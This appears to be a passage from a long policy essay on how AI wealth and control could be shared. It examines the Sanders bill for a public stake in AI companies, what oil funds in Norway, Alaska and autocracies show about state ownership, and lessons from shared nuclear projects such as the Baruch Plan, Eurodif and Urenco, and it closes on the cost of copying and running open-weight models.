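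Each year Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's value on direct payments, health care, education and housing. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to The Center Square. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 per American, so payments could reach that size only if Congress spent the full 5% on them and the shares kept their value after the government took half of each company.

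It is also unclear where the cash would come from. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell its shares. Fast-growing AI companies usually reinvest their money and pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund could be worth trillions but have hardly any income. The commission might use its votes to demand dividends, but the companies would then have less to spend on compute or safety research.

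The bill would make ownership more equal within the United States but not across the world. In the simplified example above, in which 9% of humanity own the company, dividing half of it equally among Americans would raise the global coefficient slightly, from 0.91 to 0.92. Americans without shares would gain, while a Norwegian pensioner or an Emirati fund would lose half their claim. Like Baig and Annett, Sanders bases his argument on the training data, but the bill would pay only Americans.

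The US bill seeking a 50 percent stake in AI companies is also the kind of measure that Bostrom's promises to investors would rule out. A congressional report warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), and critics quoted by The Center Square expect it to drive companies abroad.

When Sanders released the text of his bill, Mollenkamp (2026) judged in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that it was unlikely to become law under Republican control. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January but won't have enough seats to override a veto. Sanders has announced that his priority for next year is a separate bill to suspend advanced AI development, according to HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională*.

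### When the owner is also the regulator

A government with shares in an AI company loses money when it restricts that company, a potential conflict that Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Suppose regulators expect that delaying a new OpenAI model would cut the company's value by a tenth, or $125 billion. A public fund with a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion, or $18 per American, while a fund that owned half the company would lose $62.5 billion, or $182 per American. A government might well accept the smaller loss to avoid a serious danger, but the larger one would be harder to defend to voters who were expecting payments from the fund.

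A government stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic when they award contracts or approve models. Corporation tax already gives the government an interest in high profits, but it applies to every company. Equal percentage stakes in all the leading developers would remove most of this favouritism, though officials would still be tempted to regulate the whole industry too leniently.

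Officials who own shares personally have a stronger conflict of interest, because they bear the loss. In a draft resolution reported in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, House progressives allege that the White House's AI czar had personal investments in at least 449 companies tied to AI while he pushed to remove government obstacles. The Sanders bill would bar commissioners and their immediate families from holding such investments. Open global investment could also bar regulators from owning AI shares, but Bostrom counts on ownership by political elites to protect against expropriation, so a broad ban would weaken his model.

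Sanders thinks public ownership would make AI companies easier to regulate. His bill lends this some support, because it would let the government's directors put public safety ahead of profit without other shareholders being able to sue them. They would also learn about dangerous plans earlier than an outside regulator. But the commission would have to promote the companies' financial solvency as well as safety, and the annual payments would depend on the companies' share prices. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that giving the federal government board seats would create perverse incentives and slow innovation.

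Kalash would instead put the state's shares in a ring-fenced fund and cap or suspend its votes. This would make it harder for a president to direct the company as a shareholder, but citizens would get money without any additional say, and the government would still gain financially from weak regulation. A regulator with its own budget and leadership would help, as long as the officials who run the fund couldn't overrule it.

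A public stake could also make it harder to let a failing company go bankrupt. The Sanders bill bars its fund from rescuing AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money. The House progressives' draft calls on Congress to refuse a bailout and help the people harmed instead. Members would find that harder to vote for once millions of people were receiving annual payments from the companies' shares.

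## Whether citizens gain from what their state owns

The Sanders bill would let Congress pay Americans from an AI fund each year but would not require it to. Every form of public control relies on the government to share much of what it gains with its people. Some governments do, while others with similar incomes leave most of their citizens poor.

### How many supporters a leader needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists tried to explain this difference with selectorate theory, which they set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders mainly want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. The coalition might be half the voters in a democracy, or a few generals and relatives in a dictatorship.

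Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reduce the theory to a choice about how to spend a fixed budget. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader has $1 billion to spend in a country of two million people. The leader could spend it on clinics worth $1,500 to each person or divide it among supporters.

- If the leader needs 100 supporters, each could get $10 million in cash, and they would have little interest in clinics.
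- If the leader needs one million supporters, each could get only $1,000, so they would prefer the clinics. The other million people would benefit too.

More generally, if a public programme is worth *k* times its cost and the leader needs support from a fraction *w* of the population, supporters prefer the programme when *w* > 1/*k*. The clinics are worth three times their cost, so a leader who needs support from more than a third of the population would build them.

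An equal cash dividend is harder to explain this way. Cash is worth only what it costs, so *k* is 1, and supporters would get more if the leader paid only them. In practice, a secret ballot hides who the supporters are, and the law may require equal treatment. An equal AI dividend would therefore depend more on rules like these than on a leader's need for votes.

The leader may also keep a lot of the money. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk by two of the people who developed the theory, explains that a leader pays supporters just enough to stop them defecting to a rival. If the leader chose 100 supporters from a million eligible people, a defector might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the next coalition, so most supporters would settle for much less than $10 million. Foreigners are outside the selectorate, so on this theory a leader has no reason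 to pay them anything.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found, as they expected, that districts with small winning coalitions got more private rewards, such as maize vouchers, while those with large ones got better access to health care and electricity.

The comparisons between countries look weaker. The 2003 book reported that larger coalitions went with higher public spending, even after controlling for democracy. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that the book had controlled only for the part of each country's democracy score that coalition and selectorate size couldn't predict. Any effect that coalition size shared with democracy was therefore counted as an effect of coalition size. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy itself, the coefficient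 for coalition size changed from +2.3 to −4.5, so larger coalitions went with lower spending. Most of the book's other key findings also failed. The theory's originators accepted this criticism of their method in 2008 but reported that new tests still supported the theory.

If Clarke and Stone are right, democracies may still treat their citizens better, but for reasons other than the number of supporters a leader needs. Courts, newspapers and people's habits may be among those reasons.

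### What happens to oil money

Oil is the closest existing parallel to AI that earns enormous sums with few workers. State companies control about 75% of world production, so politicians often have direct access to the income. *Petro Rents, Political Institutions, and Hidden Wealth* (Andersen, Johannesen and colleagues, 2017) tested whether political institutions stop politicians from taking it. The study used confidential banking data to track how much money residents of each country held in 17 tax havens each quarter from 1977 to 2010.

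Oil prices depend on the world market, so a price rise gives oil-rich countries a windfall that their rulers mostly didn't cause. The researchers compared oil-rich autocracies with oil-poor ones after oil prices changed, then made the same comparison among non-autocracies.

When the oil price doubled, oil-rich autocracies' deposits in tax havens rose by an estimated 22% relative to those of oil-poor autocracies. The increase was worth nearly 1.5% of a typical country's GDP. Since a doubling of the price raised GDP in oil-rich countries by about 10%, this suggests that roughly 15% of the windfall in autocracies went into secret accounts. Outside the autocracies, the estimated rise in deposits was 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

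The 22% figure is an approximation that works best for small price changes. For a doubling in price, the exact calculation with the same coefficient is 2^0.22 − 1, or about 16%. The share diverted would stay close to 15% if the GDP estimate used the same approximation.

The contrast between regimes is also less certain than it looks from these figures. It is statistically significant when the researchers sort countries into oil-rich and oil-poor, but not when they use a continuous measure of oil income. The comparison group includes many countries that are only partly democratic. Rulers may, however, have taken more than 15%, because bank deposits make up only about a quarter of the wealth in havens and the main analysis leaves out money held through shell companies there. The rest did not necessarily reach ordinary people, since a ruler can also spend it on patronage and police.

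The study compares political institutions rather than state and private ownership, because almost all the governments in it controlled their oil income. Some evidence on ownership comes from a further test, in which Andersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in income from commodities that governments usually don't control, such as wool, rubber and rice, and found none. State control may therefore make things worse for citizens when nothing restrains the ruler, though oil also differs from wool and rice in other ways.

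Autocracies differ a good deal in how much their citizens gain from state resources. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of about $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each a single autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, but this is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

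### Norway and Alaska

Norway saves its oil income in a sovereign wealth fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion in early 2025, or more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The government spends part of the fund through the ordinary budget rather than sending people cheques. Its guideline is to spend about 3% a year, which would be roughly $9,000 per person. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a paper on AI and wages, says the fund plausibly benefits most Norwegians.

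Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service and little corruption, when it discovered oil. The economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries without these advantages can easily copy Norway. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

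Norway's sovereign wealth fund belongs only to Norwegians, who are about 0.07% of humanity. Even if they all held equal shares, the global Gini coefficient for ownership of the fund would be 0.9993. Norway could give more of the money away, but foreigners have no claim on it.

In Alaska, private companies pump most of the oil and the state collects royalties and taxes. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976, the year before the main pipeline opened, to put at least a quarter of the royalties into a permanent fund. The state has paid residents a dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, and some earlier ones were more than double that.

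Alaska's dividend seems to have helped without discouraging work much. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no overall effect on employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Matthew Berman found in 2018 that the payments had substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous families, but that the effect had shrunk over time.

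Alaska's constitution protects the capital of the state's Permanent Fund but not the annual dividend paid to residents. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the next year. The fund's savings remained intact, but the size of the dividend became part of the annual argument over the budget.

International companies, including ExxonMobil, have produced oil in both Alaska and Equatorial Guinea. Both governments received large sums, but most Equatorial Guineans gained little. Norway's state oil company and Venezuela's have also served their citizens very differently. In these cases, political institutions seem to matter more than whether a state company pumps the oil. But a few cases can't settle the question, and one critic in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* points out that Norway and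 Congo differ in too many ways for such comparisons to identify the cause.

### A government that needs its citizens less

Drago and Laine argue that advanced AI could put every government in the position of an oil state, a problem they call the intelligence curse. Governments pay for schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Citizens can also bargain by threatening to stop work. If AI did nearly all the work, the government would get its revenue from AI companies. Educating people would no longer pay for itself, and people without jobs could not bargain by threatening to strike.

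"The Intelligence Curse" suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. The paper predicts that relying on AI revenue would weaken governments' incentive to invest in their citizens more than relying on oil does, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people to run offices and armies.

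Governments may at first have too little money. Ieong, Saputra and colleagues note in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* that most rich countries tax wages more heavily than income from capital, so revenue could fall even while the economy grows if AI shifts income from wages to capital. Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026) concludes that the main burden of taxation will have to shift away from labour.

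A national project would solve this problem by paying AI profits straight into the treasury, but the government would then depend on even fewer people outside it. To tax a private AI company, a government needs some cooperation from managers and shareholders, who can resist or move abroad. With a national project, it would have its own income, as an oil ministry does. Public ownership could therefore give citizens a formal claim on the profits while weakening their means of enforcing it.

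The best reply is that elected leaders need votes, and people without jobs can still vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them. In the online discussion *Sense making about extreme power concentration*, a commenter rejects Nigeria and Congo as counterexamples because his argument covers only rich countries that are already democracies. The findings on Norway and on countries that discovered oil support his argument. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* also suggests that existing democracies might continue for a while after governments stop needing their citizens' labour.

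Being able to vote doesn't guarantee people generous public payments, even now. In 2021 the United States temporarily expanded its payments to parents, which lifted about 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose sharply the next year. Most workers also have a reason to support pensions because they expect to retire one day, but they might not have a similar reason to support permanently jobless people. A government may find it easier to ignore or cancel elections once it no longer needs people to staff its army and offices.

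*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* instead argues that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax AI income at more than 50% and distribute the revenue. It adds that the change would be gradual enough for people to see the problem and respond. But the essay accepts that only a small fraction of people own significant capital, and that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials. Its argument counters the claim that everyone would lose power, but gives much less reassurance about citizens who own nothing.

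Citizens may also remain useful taxpayers for longer than Drago and Laine expect. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, workers' share of national income is above the level that would maximise wages. Technology that lowered their share could therefore raise their pay. The model assumes a competitive economy in which people still work, so the result may apply to the early years of automation but not to a world where AI does almost everything.

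### What carries over from oil to AI

Andersen and colleagues list three reasons why politicians can easily take oil money: the profits are very large, governments control them directly, and the industry is secretive. A successful national AI project could have all three features, including secrecy, which it would need to protect its model weights. A minority stake in a listed company would be safer in this respect because its price would be public and other shareholders would notice if money disappeared.

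This also makes a country's overall level of democracy an incomplete guide to whether its citizens will gain from what the state owns. The United States is far more democratic than Equatorial Guinea, but its president can already direct companies under the Defense Production Act with little involvement from Congress. An AI project's profits would be much safer if they went through the ordinary budget, as in Norway, than if the president could spend them at his discretion.

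An AI project could lose most of its profits if it fell a year behind its competitors, whereas an oil field keeps its value even if the government wastes a year's revenue. Leaders would therefore have a reason to spend the AI project's revenue on compute instead of stealing it. Citizens might still not gain, because as long as the race continued, any dividend paid to them would leave less money for the next training run.

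AI profits are also easier to move than oil. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that countries hosting AI developers and data centres can often capture profits more easily than countries that only buy AI services, which may need to tax payments for those services as the money leaves the country. An oil-style fund would suit the United States much better than Kenya, which might have strong institutions but little AI income to put in one.

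The speed of the change could be a problem even for strong democracies. Norway had decades to adjust to oil, and oil didn't put most Norwegians out of work. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* notes that just over 30% of German workers were unemployed in 1933, when Hitler took power. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as an unlikely but very severe outcome.

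If unrest did threaten a government, its response might depend on where its money came from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model rulers who can either appease potential revolutionaries with public goods or restrict free assembly and information. Such restrictions also make it harder for people to do business, which costs a government more if it relies on their taxes than if it relies on income from oil or AI.

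*Position* therefore argues that governments should pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to. Alaska's experience suggests that the kind of law matters too. The state constitution has protected the fund's capital for half a century, while politicians cut the dividend when money was short. Congress could promise Americans an AI dividend in an ordinary law, but a later Congress could repeal it. A constitutional amendment would last longer, but it would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers and the approval of 38 states.

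## Who benefited from shared nuclear projects

Oil is a fair guide to what governments do with money. But governments feared that atomic energy, unlike oil, would let a rival win every future war. Several of them also tried to share it, and people often compare AI with atomic energy for these two reasons. In the four projects below, a participant that owned a share, had a vote or received the product often lacked one or both of the others.

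| Project | Who owned it | Who decided | Who got the technology or fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project (wartime) | US government | The president and a few officials; using the bomb also required Britain's consent | The United States, and Britain in part |
| International authority (proposed 1946, never created) | A United Nations body | UN members, with no veto over punishments | Every country, for peaceful uses only |
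| Eurodif (from 1973) | France, Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran | France, in effect | Technology: France. Fuel: European partners and outside customers |
| Urenco (from 1970) | British, Dutch and German shareholders | The three governments, unanimously | Technology: all three countries, and Pakistan by theft. Fuel: partners and outside customers |

### What Americans knew about the Manhattan Project

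American taxpayers paid for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but only seven or eight of the 531 members of Congress knew what it was, according to an interview in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The interview also describes how the congressional leadership passed $800 million for the project in secret.

According to an internal War Department memo by Patterson (1945), money for the Manhattan Project came partly from the budget of the Army's Corps of Engineers and partly from a fund labelled "Expediting Production". When the department wanted more, officials mentioned the project to a House subcommittee in general terms during a secret session. Congressional leaders told other members that the spending was part of the war effort and not to be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan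 Project*.

Harry Truman was one of the senators who asked questions, but Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, persuaded him to leave one of the project's sites out of his investigations. Truman became vice president in January 1945. According to the Department of Energy's official history, he still didn't know the project existed when President Roosevelt died on 12 April. Truman's first full briefing lasted no more than 45 minutes. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, dates it to 25 April, less than fifteen weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

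Henry Wallace, Truman's predecessor as vice president, had known much more. In December 1941 he attended a meeting of the small group that approved the project's plans, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Vice presidents apparently had no right to know about the bomb, and Roosevelt decided whom to tell.

Wartime secrecy, which may have been unavoidable, meant that Americans voted in 1944 without knowing about one of the most important things their government was doing. They owned the project on paper but could not use their votes to influence it.

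After Hiroshima, Congress gained a say in the nuclear programme and passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946. The act made the programme more accountable to Americans by putting a civilian commission in charge, but it also made the programme less useful to Britain, America's closest ally.

### Britain's promise of a share

Britain started a bomb programme before the United States did, but ran short of resources and moved its experts into the American project. In the agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill approved on 19 August 1943, each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, which gave Britain a veto over its use (Atomic Archive, *Quebec Agreement*, 1943). In July 1945, Britain consented to its use against Japan.

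Britain's other rights were weaker. It had two of the six seats on the committee that supervised the work, while the United States had three and Canada one. Unlike Intelsat's treaty, the agreement set no voting rule for this committee, and it put the committee under the governments' control. Britain would get full information about research, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants would depend on "ad hoc arrangements". The American president would decide what share of any post-war commercial advantages was fair.

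The gap in Britain's knowledge of large plants mattered most, because Britain needed that knowledge to make its own bomb material after the war. Britain seemed to have secured access to it in September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries chose to end it. In November 1945, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation".

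Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* gives the State Department's account of what followed. Talks on a new agreement had broken down by April 1946, several months before the Atomic Energy Act became law. American officials worried that one would have to go on the UN's public register and might upset negotiations there. They also didn't want to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Prime Minister Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime work and was entitled to American help. Truman replied that he had meant to share only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

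The act then turned this refusal into law. Most of the legislators who passed it hadn't been told about the wartime promises, so the secrecy hurt Britain as well as American voters.

Britain still had some leverage because it had uranium. Under an interim deal of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally. Britain built up far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947, and the two countries reached a new arrangement by January 1948. Britain got information in nine agreed areas, and the United States got most of the ore from then on. The new arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, which ended Britain's veto over the bomb's use.

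Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954, but close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, when Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. By then Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made the United States more eager to pool its efforts with allies. Britain therefore regained access after it had shown that it could develop these weapons without American help. Smaller members of an AI coalition might reasonably worry about losing access in the same way, especially if it depended on one president's promise.

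### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed that a UN Atomic Development Authority own and run the most dangerous parts of atomic energy, namely every uranium mine, refinery and plant that made bomb material. Countries could still run power reactors and do peaceful research under licence. The proposal began as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a State Department committee finished in March with a lot of help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

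The financier Bernard Baruch revised the report and presented it to the UN's atomic energy commission on 14 June. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his version as more hawkish and friendlier to business, because it left mining and refining to private firms. In his speech, Baruch still proposed that the authority manage dangerous plants, own what they produced and have the sole right to research atomic explosives (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

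The plan relied partly on "denatured" fuel to separate benefits from weapons. This fuel contained an added isotope that was supposed to make it useless for bombs, and the authority would lease it to countries for their reactors. Zaidi and Dafoe note that denaturing doesn't work as the planners hoped. Even Baruch told the commission that the public had overestimated the technique. Wide access to nuclear power would therefore have carried more risk than the original report suggested.

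The two sides argued most about vetoes and timing. Baruch wanted no veto over the punishment of countries that broke the rules, but the Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto in the UN Security Council. It had some reason to distrust majority voting, since most UN members were politically closer to the United States. A Soviet scientific adviser predicted that any controlling body would probably be American in practice.

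Several Americans thought the argument over the Security Council veto was pointless. If a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could threaten war whether or not the Council approved. A veto might have mattered more for routine decisions, such as where to build reactors, but Baruch's speech asked only to remove the veto over punishments.

Timing was a harder problem. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States was willing to give up its weapons only in step with the introduction of controls. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, wanted a ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. His proposal left enforcement largely to each country's own laws.

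Baruch's version also called for an early survey of Soviet uranium. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace pointed out that the Soviet Union had only its uranium supplies and the state of its research to bargain with, and that the plan would make it reveal both. The United States could then abandon the plan, keeping its bombs and what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. The Soviet sequence would instead have required the United States to disarm before it could check whether anyone else was building a bomb.

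The commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report of the time in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. (Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, apparently by mistake.) The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* says neither side was inclined to change its position. Soviet documents complicate this a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But the proposal would have kept the Soviet veto, and Stalin had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain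 Stalin would never have given up the bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several independent reasons to fail, so better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved it:

- Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, and Stalin didn't want foreign inspectors in the country anyway.
- Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe, where they had far fewer troops than the Soviet Union.
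- They also expected their monopoly to last for many years, so they weren't very worried about an arms race.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case. I would give more weight to the problem of stages, because it doesn't depend on Stalin. Any plan for a leader to hand over control gradually must specify who gives up what first, and each order leaves somebody exposed for a while.

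The plan would have given people in every country some protection from nuclear war, even if their government had no influence over the authority. Instead, an arms race followed, and the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Eurodif and Iran's tenth

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which contains a higher share of the easily split isotope than natural uranium does. Further enrichment produces material for bombs. In the 1970s, two groups of European countries set up companies to share the cost of enrichment, and the two groups handled access very differently.

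Eurodif built one large enrichment plant in southern France. Iran joined in the mid-1970s by taking over the share Sweden had given up. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant. The loan would have entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries.

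Iran's stake in Eurodif gave it very little control. An older report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* lists the shares as France 28%, Italy 25%, Belgium 11%, Spain 11% and a holding company called Sofidif 25%. France owned 60% of Sofidif and Iran owned 40%.

- Iran's economic share was 0.40 × 25 = 10%.
- France's was 28 + 0.60 × 25 = 43%.
- If votes followed shares and France directed Sofidif, France controlled 28 + 25 = 53% of the votes.

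The holding company in effect gave France control of Iran's votes, and therefore a majority. If Iran had held its 10% directly, France would have needed another partner to win a vote. French law alone governed the plant, and only France had access to the enrichment technology, so the other partners couldn't easily judge decisions about investing in it.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled its agreement because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. French companies tried to seize the loan repayments in the case *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*.

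By 1991 Iran wanted the uranium after all. Its foreign minister went to Paris that July to settle the final details, but a last-minute request for enriched uranium stopped the signing, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times article *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. France said the supply contract had expired in 1990, and Iran was also under Western sanctions by then. The two countries settled at the end of the year, and Iran received a total of $1.6 billion but no fuel. US consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so Iran got back only about 60% of the purchasing power it had lent.

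Iran kept its indirect stake in Eurodif. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that the stake gave Iran no access to technology and no right to uranium. France was also blocking Iran's dividends, because a Security Council resolution had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation. The Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility* claimed that Iran had been learning about enrichment through Eurodif, but this seems unlikely because Eurodif enriched uranium by pushing gas through barriers, while Iran's own programme used centrifuges.

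Iran treats the episode as proof that it can't rely on foreign fuel and has to enrich its own. France can fairly answer that Iran cancelled first. Either way, Iran's stake in Eurodif was least useful when relations were bad, which is when Iran most needed a guarantee. Eurodif sold fuel to almost 100 reactors, many in countries that owned no part of it.

### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco under a 1970 treaty. Each country held a third, and a committee of the three governments had to agree unanimously on important matters. All three had access to the centrifuge technology, and each eventually had a plant on its own soil. Arms Control Today describes this as an improvement on Eurodif because it avoided unequal status among the partners. It was also much harder for one partner to cut off another.

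Sharing the technology also gave more people a chance to steal it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the project in 1972 and saw detailed centrifuge designs. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of the designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and soon ran the country's enrichment programme. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Khan's network later sold centrifuge designs and parts to other countries, including Iran. Iran's basic centrifuge design therefore came from a consortium in which it had no stake, although it got no uranium from the one it partly owned.

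Pakistan had no share or vote in Urenco but benefited from it by stealing its technology. Many Pakistanis would say that the bomb protects them from India, but the theft made Indians less safe, and Iran's purchases of the stolen technology alarmed most of its neighbours. So a leak can widen access to a technology and leave the world as a whole worse off.

### What the physics allowed

Every nuclear plant is in some country's territory, and that country's government can seize it regardless of who owns it. Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but could do it in 12 months or less if it seized a working plant. To limit this risk, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed spreading the authority's plants among countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the authority collapsed. Urenco's three partner countries had some of this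 protection because each had a plant on its own territory. Iran had no such protection because its share was in a plant in France.

Inspectors can also count nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. Large plants handle tonnes, so small measurement errors can hide a worrying amount. But making bombs also requires ore, buildings and equipment. Under Baruch's plan, any dangerous plant that the authority didn't run would have been an obvious violation.

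Only one country can use a given kilogram of uranium, so sharing it leaves the leader with less. American plants couldn't use the ore that went to Britain in 1946. But that ore gave Britain a stockpile to bargain with in 1947, which a partner that had received only information would not have had.

Countries that developed nuclear weapons late were at less of a disadvantage than latecomers to AI might be. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can reliably strike back after an attack. Britain, France and China could therefore get much of the protection they wanted years after the United States did. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop adding much strategic value.

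Stolen nuclear designs also took years to use, whereas a thief with a model's weights and enough chips could run the model almost at once. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and printed 30,000 copies of the official American report on how the bomb was made, but it first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after starting its crash programme. Pakistan needed about a decade after Khan's return to produce enough material for a bomb. Iran bought its first centrifuge drawings in 1987 but did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006. These delays gave other governments time for sanctions, inspections and sabotage, though the Soviet Union and Pakistan still built bombs.

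## How copyable software changes the comparison

Sharing uranium leaves less for the giver, but if the United States gave Britain the weights of an AI model, American companies could keep using the model as before. Weights are non-rival, meaning one person can use them without leaving less for others. Compute, however, is rival, because a data centre can only do so much work at once.

Because software can be copied, a coalition or a worldwide body could give every member the whole product at almost no cost, which no nuclear project could do. But a file is also easy to steal and impossible to recall, and members with plenty of chips would get far more out of it than the rest.

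### What a free copy is worth

The French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. Mistral (2026) gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file). The model uses about 52 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of one). An earlier article, Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (2026), puts this figure at 49 billion. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) explains that the higher figure includes the layers that turn words into numbers and back.

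Some arithmetic shows how much easier it is to copy the model than to run it:

- At one byte per parameter, the file is about 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits.
- A 10-gigabit link carries 10 billion bits a second, so copying takes 840 seconds, or 14 minutes.
- A home connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 23 hours.
- Each active parameter takes part in roughly two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Every token therefore costs about 2 × 52 billion, or 10¹¹, operations.

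Mistral trained the model for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Franzen. Someone who downloads the file avoids that expense but still needs hardware to run it. The model selects different parameters for each token, so the entire file must stay in fast memory even though each token uses only about 5% of it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that a compressed version runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips.

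Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) describes a smaller set-up, a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory that produces about 15 tokens a second. Running nonstop, it would produce 1.3 million tokens a day. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so anyone could buy the same amount of text for less than $3.

A free copy therefore saves very little money for someone with one expensive computer, but it gives the owner a model that nobody else can change or withdraw. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts this among the benefits of open weights. Having such a copy would have mattered to foreign users of Claude Fable 5 in June, when a government order interrupted their access.

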